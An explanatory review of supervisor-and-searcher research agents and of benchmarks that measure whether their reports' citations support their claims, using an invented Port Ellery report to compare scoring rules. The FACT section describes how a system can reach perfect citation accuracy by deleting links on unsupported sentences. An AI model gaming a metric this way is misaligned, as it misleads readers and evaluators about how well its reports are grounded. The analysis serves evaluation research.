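Developers can change which models these systems use. NVIDIA makes the small Nemotron Nano the default for AI-Q's searchers, but one of its sample configurations uses the larger Nemotron 3 Super for planning and searching and GPT-5 as the supervisor. Any result for one of these systems therefore depends on the particular models used as much as on the design.

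AI-Q's planner searches before it writes the outline. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, the planner creates four to six search queries and matches them with sections of the report. The plan that reaches the supervisor usually has no citations, even when it contains facts from the web.

When a searcher sends a query, Tavily returns text copied from the top three results and a machine-written answer that covers all three. The searcher then writes a note with numbered citations, and the program appends passages from the cited pages. The supervisor can also request a list of all the addresses verified during the run. Each entry has a number, a title and an address but none of the page's text, so the supervisor may cite a page based only on its title.

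One of AI-Q's reports discussed a new United States Space Force office for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon. Tavily's answer included a commitment to share tracking data with NASA and other bodies and put it into joint databases, but this was not in any of the pages Tavily had retrieved. The searcher wrote in its note that the office would integrate the data into joint databases, and attached the addresses Tavily had supplied. The supervisor then wrote that public reporting indicated "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA [space situational awareness] databases", and cited three real articles.

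Both agents had reported their input faithfully and kept the citations, but by the last step a commitment that no page contained was attributed to several articles. The supervisor could probably have noticed this, since AI-Q's notes normally come with passages from the cited pages, but the note's own wording is easier to use.

AI-Q can also lose a correct citation. A searcher's note said that Berkshire Hathaway would keep most of its major holdings regardless of their price relative to their value, and cited the company's 1992 letter to shareholders. The supervisor paraphrased the sentence without the citation. In another report, the supervisor used figures on central banks' reserves from a note that cited a World Bank document, but it attached the address of a different World Bank document. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists citation verification among AI-Q's features, yet Hirsch and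 colleagues found that about two-fifths of the sentences that needed a citation had none that supported them.

In MS-Agent, the supervisor writes its plan before any web search. GPT-5 nano then reads up to 50,000 characters of each retrieved page, one page at a time, and produces a summary and key excerpts. Pages shorter than 2,000 characters go through unchanged.

The searcher writes evidence notes from this material. Each note has an identifier, the findings, any contradicting evidence, and a list of source addresses graded by quality. The searcher also writes a synthesis of its findings that cites the notes by identifier. A separate agent, the reporter, drafts the report chapter by chapter from the notes and syntheses, and the supervisor edits the draft by replacing passages.

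Hirsch and colleagues give an example of a synthesis that describes Berkshire's cautious borrowing and its trust in local managers, and cites note 02e74b. At this point the claim can be traced, because the note lists the addresses it came from. But the list covers the note as a whole, so if it has three addresses, the reporter can't tell from it which one supports a particular sentence.

The reporter may also cite the note in its chapter by its identifier, which the supervisor is then supposed to replace with a web address. Sometimes the supervisor doesn't, and the published report cites an internal note that readers can't open. Where two sources disagree, the reporter may cite a record of the conflict, which points to notes, which point to web addresses. A program could replace all these identifiers, since the system already stores the connections, but it might attach more addresses to a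 sentence than the sentence needs.

*TrajectoryKit* is a lightweight framework that runs on the user's own graphics processor. Only its searchers have tools for searching the web and fetching documents. The supervisor can assign a question to a searcher, request a summary of a single page whose address it already knows, rewrite the draft, reread earlier drafts, or publish the report.

The searchers' answers have no numbered citations, so the supervisor has to match sentences with sources when it writes. Suppose a searcher correctly reports that Port Ellery's waiting times fell by a fifth on two of fourteen routes. The supervisor adds the claim to its draft and cites it as 3, the third entry in its source list. When another searcher reports on a different town, the supervisor rewrites the whole draft, so it has to reproduce the Port Ellery sentence, its citation number and the source list.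 It could drop "two of fourteen routes" at this point, or put a new source in third place.

The program turns each number into a link to the matching entry in the list when the report is published. This prevents the problem with internal identifiers in MS-Agent, but the program can't check whether each number still matches the right entry. If the numbering has shifted, the link will work but lead to a page about something else.

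### What repeated editing does to a text

TrajectoryKit's full redrafts, Han and colleagues' 20 rounds of revision and the supervisor's edits in MS-Agent all rely on a model's ability to change one part of a document and leave the rest alone. Laban and colleagues tested something close to this by having models make and then undo a series of edits. By the end, the strongest models had lost or corrupted about a quarter of the content.

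About 80 per cent of the damage came from occasional failures in which a single edit and its reversal lowered the score by at least ten points out of 100. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55 per cent of its 20-edit runs. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest models mostly kept it but introduced errors. These errors are worse for grounding than deletions, because an altered figure can keep its citation and look as trustworthy as before.

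After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens but only 60 on documents of 10,000, and WebWeaver's reports are more than 20,000 tokens long. Irrelevant documents in the context window lowered the model's score by less than half a point after two edits but by about six points after 20. Models also did worse on ordinary prose than on program code, and worse at splitting, merging and reorganising than at local changes.

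Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse than without them. But the models often used the tools to write out whole files, so the result is weak evidence about small replacements like those MS-Agent's supervisor makes. Such replacements may well be safer than TrajectoryKit's complete redrafts, because the model can change a few lines without writing out the whole document again.

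The size of the loss doesn't carry over to research reports, partly because the model in the test made each edit in a new session, without the earlier versions. A research system's reviser usually has the notes, and sometimes the old drafts, so it could restore a lost detail. But revising a research report probably does produce the same pattern of rare, serious errors in passages that nobody asked the model to change.

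Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested this on research agents. They gave five systems, including LangChain's, simulated feedback on reports the systems had written. Some feedback asked for a missing point, some for a change of format, and some just told the agent to reflect and revise. The agents carried out about 90 per cent of the specific requests, but in doing so they damaged 16 to 28 per cent of what the reports had covered, measured against experts' lists of points that a good report should include.

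Revising the reports also weakened their citations. LangChain's system, running on small GPT-4.1 models, started with 73 to 83 per cent of its cited claims supported, depending on the set of questions. That share fell by 5 to 9 percentage points after a request to add one missing point. For OpenAI's agent, it fell by 9 to 20 points after requests that concerned only the format. When Perplexity's agent was told to reflect on its report, it returned a version with no citations 68 per cent of the time.

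These agents could search again while revising, so some of the losses may come from new research rather than careless editing. The models were also fairly small. Still, the test is much closer to report writing than the one by Laban and colleagues, and it shows that even one revision can do noticeable harm.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving the revision to a separate agent that was good at following instructions. In reports by OpenAI's agent, content requests then damaged 11 per cent of the points already covered, down from 30 per cent when the original agent revised. But the share of cited claims with support fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 22 for the original agent. The separate agent ran on a small Qwen model, the same size as the one that reached only 25 per cent citation accuracy in WebWeaver before training, so a stronger reviser might have kept more of the citations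 intact.

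## What changes when searchers work in a fixed archive instead of the open web?

A fixed archive makes it easier to tell why a report's citations get worse during revision. On the open web, the cause may be the agent, the search engine or a web page that has changed in the meantime. An archive's contents, which might be news articles, scientific papers or company files, stay the same, so researchers can repeat a run or swap agents without changing the sources.

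Pages on the open web are much less stable than those in a fixed archive. For a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Improving Completeness in Deep Research Agents through Targeted Enrichment*, Wonnink (2026) tested a system on a saved copy of 87 million web pages. The citation-checking software looked for the cited pages on the live web and failed to retrieve 40 per cent of them. Wonnink then searched the saved copy and found 99.3 per cent.

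An archive also makes invented and missing sources easier to detect. Every document has an identifier, so a program can immediately check whether a cited document exists. If people have recorded which documents contain which facts, the program can also list the documents a searcher missed. *CoverageBench* (2026) builds such a record for a news collection by linking expected facts to the articles that reports correctly cited for them. The record is incomplete because nobody can read millions of articles.

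The main drawback of a fixed archive is its limited coverage. A news archive that ends in July 2024 can't answer a question about 2025, and the report should make that clear. An agent may find it hard to establish that the archive lacks an answer, since a search can also return nothing because the agent used the wrong search terms.

### The search engine or the agent?

BrowseComp, the test in which agents look for obscure facts, normally runs on the live web, so a high score could reflect a capable agent or a good search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) moved 830 of its questions to a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. Annotators confirmed that the collection contained enough evidence to answer each question. The collection also contains about 76 pages per question that look relevant but don't help.

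The researchers could then change one part at a time. The table shows how many questions each agent answered correctly with keyword search, with a search engine that matches texts by meaning, and with all the evidence in its context window.

| Agent | Keyword search | Search by meaning | Evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | Not tested |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | Not tested |
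| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question when it had the evidence, so its low scores came mostly from failing to find the right documents. The better search engine more than doubled its score, but a good engine is not enough if the agent stops searching early. With the same engine, GPT-5 scored twice as high. It searched about 22 times per question and found 79 per cent of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 searched 9 times and found 37 per cent.

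The better search engine also raised the share of Opus 4's citations that pointed to an evidence document, from 35 to 59 per cent. This doesn't show whether each sentence had support, but a writer can hardly cite a document that no search returned. The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could open whole documents, its score rose from 35 to 44 per cent.

These models are from 2025, and a collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues added more than nine million pages, the better engine kept its lead, although the two weak agents they tested with it lost two or three points. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of the test with 553 million documents. An archive also allows methods that are impossible on the web. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the files directly with command-line tools, without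 a search index.

### Cited reports from a news archive

RAGTIME has systems write whole reports with citations, rather than the short answers required in BrowseComp-Plus. It is part of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of four million news articles from August 2021 to July 2024, split evenly between Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian.

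Each request describes the reader as well as the question. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition in South America wants to know the theories about how and why the Incas built Machu Picchu. The system has to write a report in English that cites articles from the collection and is no longer than 2,000 or 10,000 characters.

NIST's assessors read articles that the systems had retrieved or cited and noted the useful facts. They turned the important ones into questions with answers, called nuggets, about 16 per request. For the shorter reports, they checked which nuggets each sentence covered and whether the cited articles supported the sentence. A sentence counts as supported only if every article it cites fully supports it on its own, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two articles and cites both fails. A nugget counts as covered only if the sentence containing it is supported.

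RAGTIME's assessors completed a request only after they had found ten articles with useful facts, so RAGTIME doesn't test whether a system will report that the archive has no answer. BrowseComp-Plus doesn't test this either, because it kept only questions that could be answered from its documents.

Thirteen teams took part in 2025. The table shows selected results for the shorter reports. Support was scored mostly by people, and also by an automatic judge running on Llama 3 70B.

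| System | Nuggets covered | Sentences supported, mostly human scoring | Sentences supported, automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 22.7% | 55.0% | 77.1% |
| North Carolina State, highest coverage | 23.2% | 31.2% | 73.2% |
| Johns Hopkins, highest support | 17.8% | 64.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT Researcher, writing from notes | 19.6% | 52.4% | 86.5% |
| GPT Researcher, writing from snippets | 14.1% | 49.9% | 85.3% |
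| GPT Researcher, writing from whole documents | 13.8% | 39.4% | 79.6% |

The organisers' baseline had the best combined score for coverage and support, narrowly beating more elaborate systems, including several teams of agents. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), the baseline generates ten queries, takes the top three documents for each, extracts facts and groups them to reduce repetition.

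Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks. The automatic scores fit this conclusion, but the mostly human scores don't. Those human scores may be too low, though. People made only 17,071 of the 25,032 judgements because of an error in assigning the work, and GPT-5 Mini, which made the rest, was strict. The systems ranked almost as they would have if it had rejected every citation it judged. The true level of support probably lies between the two columns.

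Coverage is low partly because 2,000 characters, about 300 words, leaves little space. On the longer reports, which only the automatic judge scored, the best system covered 64 per cent of the nuggets, compared with 50 per cent on the shorter ones.

A team at Johns Hopkins ran GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, three times with the same combination of search methods but different material to write from. According to NIST, the agent wrote from notes on the most informative parts of each document in one run, from entire documents in another, and from the snippets it ranked as most useful in the third. Notes gave the best coverage and support, and whole documents the worst. This agrees with WebWeaver's finding that a writer does better with less material at once, and suggests that the benefit can outweigh the details lost in note-taking. But all three runs used the same research agent,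 and the assessors scored only 34 requests.

### HERO, from question to report

The University of Amsterdam entered RAGTIME with a multi-agent system related to HERO (High Enrichment Retrieval Orchestrator), which Wonnink's thesis describes. HERO is designed to leave fewer gaps in a report.

A model first proposes several times as many sub-questions as HERO will use, on subjects such as government policy, consumer behaviour, wars and refining. A program turns each one into a vector, so that sub-questions with similar meanings have similar vectors. It then looks for the set *Q* that gives the highest value of

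*f*(*Q*) = Σⱼ max(*α* · sim(*e*₀, *e*ⱼ), maxᵢ sim(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

Here *e*₀ is the vector for the user's question, *e*ⱼ for any candidate and *e*ᵢ for a chosen sub-question, and sim measures how similar two vectors are. The sum is high when every candidate resembles at least one chosen sub-question, so choosing two near-duplicates adds little. The program picks sub-questions one at a time, which guarantees at least 63 per cent of the best possible value. The guarantee doesn't cover angles that the model never proposed.

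Wonnink treats *α*, set at 0.6, as a weight on relevance, but the formula seems to work the other way. With a higher *α*, candidate sub-questions close to the user's question count as already covered, so the formula favours those further from it.

Each chosen sub-question goes to its own chain of small agents. The first picks out relevant excerpts from the retrieved documents and records their sources, the second merges the excerpts into a cited paragraph, and the third looks for gaps. In the petrol example, the paragraph on consumers contained little more than the point that demand's response to prices varies over time. The third agent judged this too shallow, searched for a comparison of short-term and long-term responses, and appended what it found without changing the original paragraph.

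Each chain has access to the others' topics but not their findings. After up to three rounds of three sub-questions, GPT-5 writes the report from all the paragraphs, without the source documents.

The RAGTIME entry dates from August 2025 and used weaker models. On the shorter reports, the automatic judge found 37 per cent of the nuggets, the most of any English-only entry, but it found support for only 15 per cent of sentences. The support score based mostly on human judgments was zero. Because the cited identifiers matched real articles, a score of exactly zero suggests a technical fault, such as citations attached to the wrong sentences. NIST's record of the run lists no post-processing that might have caught it.

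In the thesis, HERO did much better on 100 general questions about the saved web pages. Its reports contained 67.6 per cent of the expected key points, compared with 64.7 per cent for GPT Researcher, and its citations scored 84.9 out of 100 for support, compared with GPT Researcher's 85.4. The GPT Researcher figures came from an earlier paper, and HERO probably benefited from newer models, so its small lead in coverage is weak evidence for the design. In a test on 20 questions, coverage fell by 3.6 points without the gap-filling step and by 5.3 points when the program chose sub-questions at random. Scores varied so widely between questions that neither result is firm evidence.

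One of HERO's failures would be harder to diagnose on the live web. Its report argued against the death penalty when Wonnink asked whether it should be legal, but argued for it when the question was why it should be allowed. The same archive was available both times, so a change in the sources can't explain the reversal. Even when a system cites its sources accurately, it can select ones that suit the question.

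### An archive of scientific papers

OpenScholar, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, answers questions using a store of 45 million open-access papers. Asai and colleagues published it in *Nature* in February 2026. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) presents it as a remedy for models that cite irrelevant work or invent sources.

OpenScholar has no supervisor. One model retrieves passages, ranks them, drafts an answer and then reviews the draft. If a claim lacks support, the model runs another quick search to verify it. In the original tests, OpenScholar also used some web search, so the archive wasn't completely closed. Wonnink left out the web search when reusing the set-up.

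The published scores, which Wonnink reproduces, help separate the benefit of the archive from that of the checks. Each score combines citation recall and precision into one number out of 100. On four sets of questions that required several papers, GPT-4o scored almost zero on its own, 22 to 36 with passages from the paper store, and 38 to 52 with the full OpenScholar procedure. The model was the same throughout, so better ranking and the review of drafts probably account for most of the second gain.

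OpenScholar's answers also improved. On computer science questions, a version with a small model scored 51.1 for correctness, against 45.0 for GPT-4o alone and 45.6 for PaperQA2, an agent that searches scientific papers. According to Nature Asia (2026), evaluators found OpenScholar's answers more helpful than experts' answers about 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Length may partly explain this preference. Answers from the two versions averaged 706 and 1,447 words, while the experts' averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

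HERO's citation scores ranged from 47 to 73 across the four sets and were higher than those of every version of OpenScholar on three of them. Wonnink used newer models and only the first 50 questions from each set, so this is weak evidence that several agents cite better than one.

### Company data

A company's data is only partly a fixed archive. Old reports may stay the same, but staff update customer records every day, and a database query returns a figure with no page to cite. For a reader to check that figure, the system would have to store the query, its result and the time it ran.

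*Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Salesforce built for company data. A planning agent divides the request among four search agents, which cover the general web, academic work, the code-sharing site GitHub, and LinkedIn. Other tools let the system query databases and analyse files. It looks for gaps as it works, and users can redirect the research through a shared to-do list. Their input could help because an employee may know that a file is out of date when nothing in the file shows it.

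According to a summary of the paper *Enterprise Deep Research*, the system of the same name scored 49.9 out of 100 on DeepResearch Bench and used a quarter as many tokens as LangChain's system. The benchmark uses general research tasks, so the score doesn't show how well the system handles private records. *DRBench* (2025) comes closer to testing this, with 100 tasks that combine web pages with company files such as emails and spreadsheets. Its main measure is how many of the expected insights a report contains.

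### The same agents on the web and in an archive

No published study seems to have given the same agents the same questions on the open web and in a fixed archive and compared how many of their claims were supported. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) comes close. It tests a multi-agent system with public web search alone and with added searches of a company's knowledge base, customer records and conversations. But the second version keeps web search, so the agents have more material as well as different material.

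In Wonnink's results, HERO's combined citation score was 91.6 on saved web pages and far lower on scientific papers, but Wonnink warns against comparing the two. The web test counted a claim towards recall if it had any citation, while the test on papers required the citation to support the claim.

Work on supervisor-and-searcher systems in historical, legal or old newspaper archives also seems scarce. *Reading Beyond OCR Noise* (2026) covers retrieval from legislative records in Hindi, Punjabi and English, where the software that turns scanned pages into text makes mistakes. These mistakes occur before any agent reads the document, so a sentence in a report could match the digital text and still misreport the printed page.

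A fixed archive should help most with dead links and invented sources. In one RAGTIME team's reports, more than a third of the cited identifiers appear to have matched nothing in the collection, and a program could have removed them all before anyone read the reports. But a model can misstate an archived article as easily as a live web page.

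## How is the grounding of a report measured?

Researchers measure how often a system misstates its sources by comparing each claim in its reports with those sources. This is slow, so they usually leave most of the checking to an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim.

Measuring a report's grounding takes six steps. The checker splits the report into sentences or smaller claims, decides which of them need a citation, matches citations with claims, obtains the text of the sources, judges whether that text supports the claims, and computes a score. Researchers make different choices at each step, and two reasonable sets of choices can give the same report very different scores.

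### Recall and precision in a ten-sentence report

Suppose a system has written this short report on the buses of Port Ellery, the invented town from earlier.

| | Sentence | Needs a citation? | Citations | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This report looks at Port Ellery's attempt to shorten its bus queues. | No | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The town has fourteen bus routes. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
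| 3 | In March 2023 it hired twelve drivers. | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | It put extra buses on two routes. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | The extra buses ran for six months. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | They cost £400,000. | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Port Ellery cut its bus waiting times by a fifth in 2023. | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Passenger numbers rose by a tenth. | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Most drivers want the extra buses back. | Yes | 0 | 0 |
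| 10 | Other towns may find the experience useful. | No | 0 | 0 |

Sentences 4 to 6 cite the town's budget paper, which supports them. Sentence 7 cites the transport office's review, which reports a six-month trial and a fall in waiting times on only two routes. Sentence 8 cites the ferry timetable, but its passenger figure is in the town's annual report, which sentence 2 cites.

Citation recall is the share of sentences needing a citation whose cited sources support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Let *N* be the set of sentences that need a citation and *C*ₛ the set of pages cited for sentence *s*. Let sup(*s*, *X*) be 1 if the pages in *X* together support the sentence, and 0 if they don't. Then

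recall = Σₛ sup(*s*, *C*ₛ) / |*N*|

precision = Σₛ Σ꜀ sup(*s*, {*c*}) / Σₛ |*C*ₛ|

where *c* runs over the pages cited for each sentence. Five of the eight sentences that need a citation have support, so recall is 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. Seven of the nine citations support their sentences, so precision is 7/9, or 77.8 per cent. Sentence 9 lowers recall but not precision, because it has no citation that could fail.

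A system could raise its recall by attaching every source to every sentence. If it attached all seven pages cited in the report to each of the eight sentences, sentence 8 would gain a citation to the annual report, and recall would rise to 75 per cent. But perhaps only eight of the 56 citations would support their sentences, for a precision of 14 per cent, and a reader would have to search seven pages to check one sentence.

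Researchers don't always use the same names for these measures. Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) call their version of recall "claim coverage" in *DeepScholar-Bench*. WebWeaver's "citation accuracy" is a form of precision, so it isn't comparable with the recall that Hirsch and colleagues measured for AI-Q.

### Sentences or smaller claims?

Hirsch and colleagues divide reports into sentences, because research systems usually attach citations to sentences. This is simple, but it makes the score depend on the writer's style. Suppose the writer merged sentences 4, 5 and 7 into "Port Ellery put extra buses on two routes for six months and cut its bus waiting times by a fifth in 2023", and kept all three citations. The new sentence fails because of its last claim. Six sentences now need a citation and three of them have support, so recall falls to 50 per cent although the report contains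 the same facts.

Precision may rise instead, because Patel and colleagues accept a citation if the source supports at least one claim in the sentence. The transport office's review supports the part about the trial, so its citation now passes, and precision rises to 8/9, or 88.9 per cent.

Checking smaller claims avoids this problem but requires a model to find them. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 50 expert-level reports, uses GPT-5 mini for this. In a test against human annotation, the model extracted about 5.2 claims per paragraph, while the annotators extracted 7.2. The model's claims covered 91 per cent of the annotators' claims, so it had probably combined some, but it also missed some. A report is not penalised for a false claim that the model misses.

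### Which claims need a citation?

Hirsch and colleagues ask a language model whether each sentence needs a citation, and discard those that don't. Patel and colleagues average over every sentence. On the Port Ellery report, Patel and colleagues' rule could lower recall from 62.5 to 50 per cent, because the opening and closing sentences would count as failures. Their benchmark asks for the related-work section of a scientific paper, and they make the rule less strict by treating the paper's abstract, which the system receives with the request, as a source for every sentence.

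DEER sorts claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citation. Types B and C have none, but rely on a source cited earlier in the same paragraph or in a previous one. Types D to F include remarks about the report's structure, claims internal to the report, and claims with no source that the checker can identify. DEER checks only types A to C against sources.

In an example from the paper, a sentence with a citation says that certain solar cells achieved efficiencies above 45 per cent in laboratories. The next sentence attributes this to their layers of different materials. It has no citation, so the checker tests it against the source cited for the first sentence. A later sentence says the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. The checker finds no source for this and classifies it as type F.

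A reader would probably want evidence for the hurricane claim more than for the others, but the check excludes it. If the checker also excluded sentence 9 of the Port Ellery report, the share of supported sentences would rise from 5/8 to 5/7, or 71.4 per cent. DEER also measures evidence coverage, which may penalise some gaps of this kind.

Sorting claims by type is difficult. GPT-5 mini scored 79 out of 100 at separating types A to C from the rest, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included claims.

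### What does a citation at the end of a paragraph cover?

Human writers often support a whole paragraph with one citation. Suppose sentences 4 to 6 form a paragraph with a single link to the budget paper, after sentence 6. The paper supports all three sentences, but a checker that looks for a citation only within each sentence will reject sentences 4 and 5.

Patel and colleagues also accept a source cited one sentence before or after the claim. They tried windows of up to five sentences on either side, and every system's coverage rose as the window grew. They kept the one-sentence window for their main results, because a distant citation makes a claim harder for readers to verify.

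Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, use fixed rules to match citations with claims, so this step requires no language model. A citation at the end of a passage applies to all the uncited sentences before it in that passage. DEER works in the opposite direction. A language model identifies the earlier sentences on which a claim depends, and the claim inherits their citations:

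*V*(*sᵢ*) = *C*(*sᵢ*) ∪ ⋃ *C*(*sₖ*), for all *k* in *R*(*sᵢ*)

Here *C*(*sᵢ*) is the set of sources cited in sentence *i*, *R*(*sᵢ*) is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, and *V*(*sᵢ*) is the set of sources to check. A source inherited from an earlier sentence must still support the claim, so a wrong guess about *R* doesn't automatically earn the report credit.

The table shows how each rule would affect the Port Ellery report's recall if the paragraph had only one citation, either at its end or after its first sentence, and no other page in the report supported its sentences.

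| Where the checker looks for a source | Citation at the end | Citation after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence only | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence either side (Patel and colleagues) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Next citation in the passage (Onweller and colleagues) | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Earlier sentences the claim depends on (DEER) | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Only the position of one link has changed, and the report is equally well grounded in every case. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore check where each usually puts its citations, because a rule may favour one system's placement.

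Matching citations to sentences more generously can never lower recall, because a sentence that needs a citation and has none already counts as a failure. However, it can lower a score based on claim-citation pairs. If sentences 1 and 2 of the Port Ellery report were in the same passage, the rule used by Onweller and colleagues would also attach both of sentence 2's links to sentence 1, the introductory sentence. A strict judge might reject these two extra pairs, which would reduce precision from 7/9 to 7/11, or 63.6 per cent.

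### Fetching pages again or using the saved text

Onweller and colleagues fetch each cited page from the live web. This tests the citation as a reader would find it, but the page may have changed since the system read it, or the site may block automated visitors. Wonnink's checks failed for many live pages that were still in the saved copy.

If Port Ellery moved its budget paper to a new web address, sentences 4 to 6 would lose their support. Recall would fall to 25 per cent and precision to 4/9, or 44.4 per cent. Some checkers might instead leave out any citation they can't open, which would give a precision of 4/6, or 66.7 per cent. If the checker used the text saved in the trace, recall would stay at 62.5 per cent and precision at 77.8 per cent.

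Saved text better shows whether the writer misused its sources, while live pages better show whether a reader can verify the report. A study could measure both by checking support against the saved text and reporting dead links separately.

In a supervisor-and-searcher system, the checker also has to choose which saved text to check the report against. The trace may contain the page, an extract from it, a summary and a searcher's note, but only the page can show whether the report is grounded. For example, if the note wrongly says that waits fell across the whole town, sentence 7 would pass a check against the note even though the page doesn't support it.

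Checking claims against less of the source text can also make a report look worse. Patel and colleagues checked the AI systems' claims against the passages the model received. They didn't know which passages the citations in the human-written comparison sections referred to, so they could check those claims only against the cited sources' titles and abstracts. This underestimated the human writers, so the team replaced the writers' automatic scores with estimates from a small manual check, which put precision at 90 per cent and coverage at 85 per cent.

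Checking long pages in full is expensive, so DEER's checker selects the passages most relevant to each claim. In one test, this cut the cost by almost three-quarters, but the checker's accuracy score fell from 91.6 to 87.3 out of 100, perhaps because it sometimes missed the passage that contained the evidence.

### How much support is enough?

The page cited for sentence 7 has the right town, percentage and year, but applies them to two routes. Most of these methods allow only yes or no, so a strict judge has to give this citation no credit, as with the link to the ferry timetable. With half a point for partial support, recall would be 5.5/8, or 68.8 per cent, and precision 7.5/9, or 83.3 per cent.

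Half a point for partial support is hard to interpret. It could mean that the source supports one of a sentence's two claims, or that it supports a weaker version of a single claim. Splitting the sentence into smaller claims helps only in the first case. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) deals with a similar choice in grading the general quality of reports by using both a three-level scale and a two-level scale that counts partial success as failure.

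Onweller and colleagues ask three separate yes-or-no questions about each link: whether it works, whether the page is about the same subject as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts. If all nine links in the Port Ellery report work, it scores 100 per cent on the first question. The ferry timetable lowers its relevance score to 88.9 per cent. The timetable and the review of the two routes both fail the factual check, so the report scores 77.8 per cent on facts. Separate scores help a developer see what went wrong, which a single score wouldn't. But the judge gives a zero on facts whether the source contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it, or leaves the matter uncertain, and these are very different errors.

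Measures disagree on how to score a sentence that combines several sources. Suppose a sentence compares Port Ellery with another town and cites a page on each. Together the pages support it, so it counts towards recall under the formula above. Neither page supports the whole comparison alone, so both citations fail under a strict version of precision. Patel and colleagues would accept both citations because each supports part of the sentence, but RAGTIME's assessors would reject the sentence. Comparisons between sources are often the most useful part of a research report, so a rule that penalises them could lead systems to write lists of separate facts instead.

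### FACT, and the advantage of citing little

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced 100 research tasks and two scoring methods, FACT for citations and RACE for the quality of the report.

For FACT, a judge model lists the report's cited statements, each with the web address cited for it. If several statements with the same address express the same fact, the judge keeps only one, so a system can't raise its score by repeating itself. A program then fetches the pages again, and the judge decides whether each page contains enough evidence for the statement that cites it.

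Let *Uₜ* be the number of pairs in the report on task *t*, *Sₜ* the number with support, and *T* the number of tasks. FACT gives two scores:

citation accuracy = (1/*T*) Σₜ *Sₜ*/*Uₜ*

effective citations = (1/*T*) Σₜ *Sₜ*

A report with no pairs gets an accuracy of zero. The Port Ellery report has nine pairs, seven of which are supported, so its accuracy is 77.8 per cent and it has seven effective citations.

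Sentence 9 has no link, so it doesn't count toward accuracy. A system can therefore improve its accuracy by removing links instead of correcting sentences, as these versions of the report show.

| Version of the report | Recall | FACT accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 62.5% | 77.8% | 7 |
| Without the links on sentences 7 and 8 | 62.5% | 100% | 7 |
| With only one link, on sentence 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 1 |
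| Without any links | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second version still contains every unsupported claim but now receives a perfect accuracy score. The third also receives a perfect score, even though it is almost impossible to check.

The number of effective citations reveals the third version but not the second. It is also higher for longer reports, because a report twice as long with the same proportion of errors has twice as many effective citations. In the original tests, GPT-4.1 with web search had 88 per cent accuracy but fewer than five effective citations per report, while Google's product had 81 per cent accuracy and 111 effective citations per report. These figures don't show how many factual sentences had no citation.

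FACT calculates accuracy for each report and then averages the results, so short reports count as much as long ones. This describes a typical report better than pooling all the citations would, but a typical citation less well. For example, if one report has two good citations out of two and another has 50 out of 100, their average accuracy is 75 per cent, while pooling gives 52/102, or 51 per cent.

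### Why RACE doesn't measure grounding

RACE uses a judge model to score comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well the report follows instructions. The model first weights these four qualities for the task, averaging the weights over several runs. For an investment question, for example, insight might get more weight than readability. The model then writes detailed criteria and gives each one a weight.

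The judge reads the new report alongside a reference report and gives both a score from 0 to 10 on each criterion. If the weighted totals are *S* for the new report and *R* for the reference, the final score is

RACE = *S* / (*S* + *R*)

A report as good as the reference therefore scores 0.5, which researchers often write as 50. A report that totals 8 scores 57 if the reference totals 6. Du and colleagues included the reference because a judge that read reports one at a time tended to give them all high marks. The references came from Google's Deep Research in April 2025, so a score above 50 means that a report beat one from an early product, not that it matched a human expert's.

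Before the judge reads a report, another model removes every citation and the list of references. Du and colleagues added this step because long or complicated citations could distort the judge's scores. Without citations, all four versions of the Port Ellery report in the table above would look the same to the judge.

When developers quote a DeepResearch Bench score, they often mean RACE alone. *Web$hell* (2026) gives the overall RACE score for its agents, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) explicitly leaves out FACT. The Baidu score given earlier was also a RACE score.

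### Did the system find the right sources and facts?

A report can have perfect recall and precision while relying on poor sources or missing the main point. DeepScholar-Bench adds three measures of the sources. In one, a judge rates how relevant each source is. In another, a program calculates how many of the important references in the human-written section the system also found.

The third measure, document importance, compares how often other papers cite the system's sources with how often they cite the human writer's. The score is the median citation count of the system's sources divided by that of the human's, capped at 1. Patel and colleagues use medians because a few highly cited papers dominate the mean. References in the human-written sections had a mean of 478 citations but a median of only 31.

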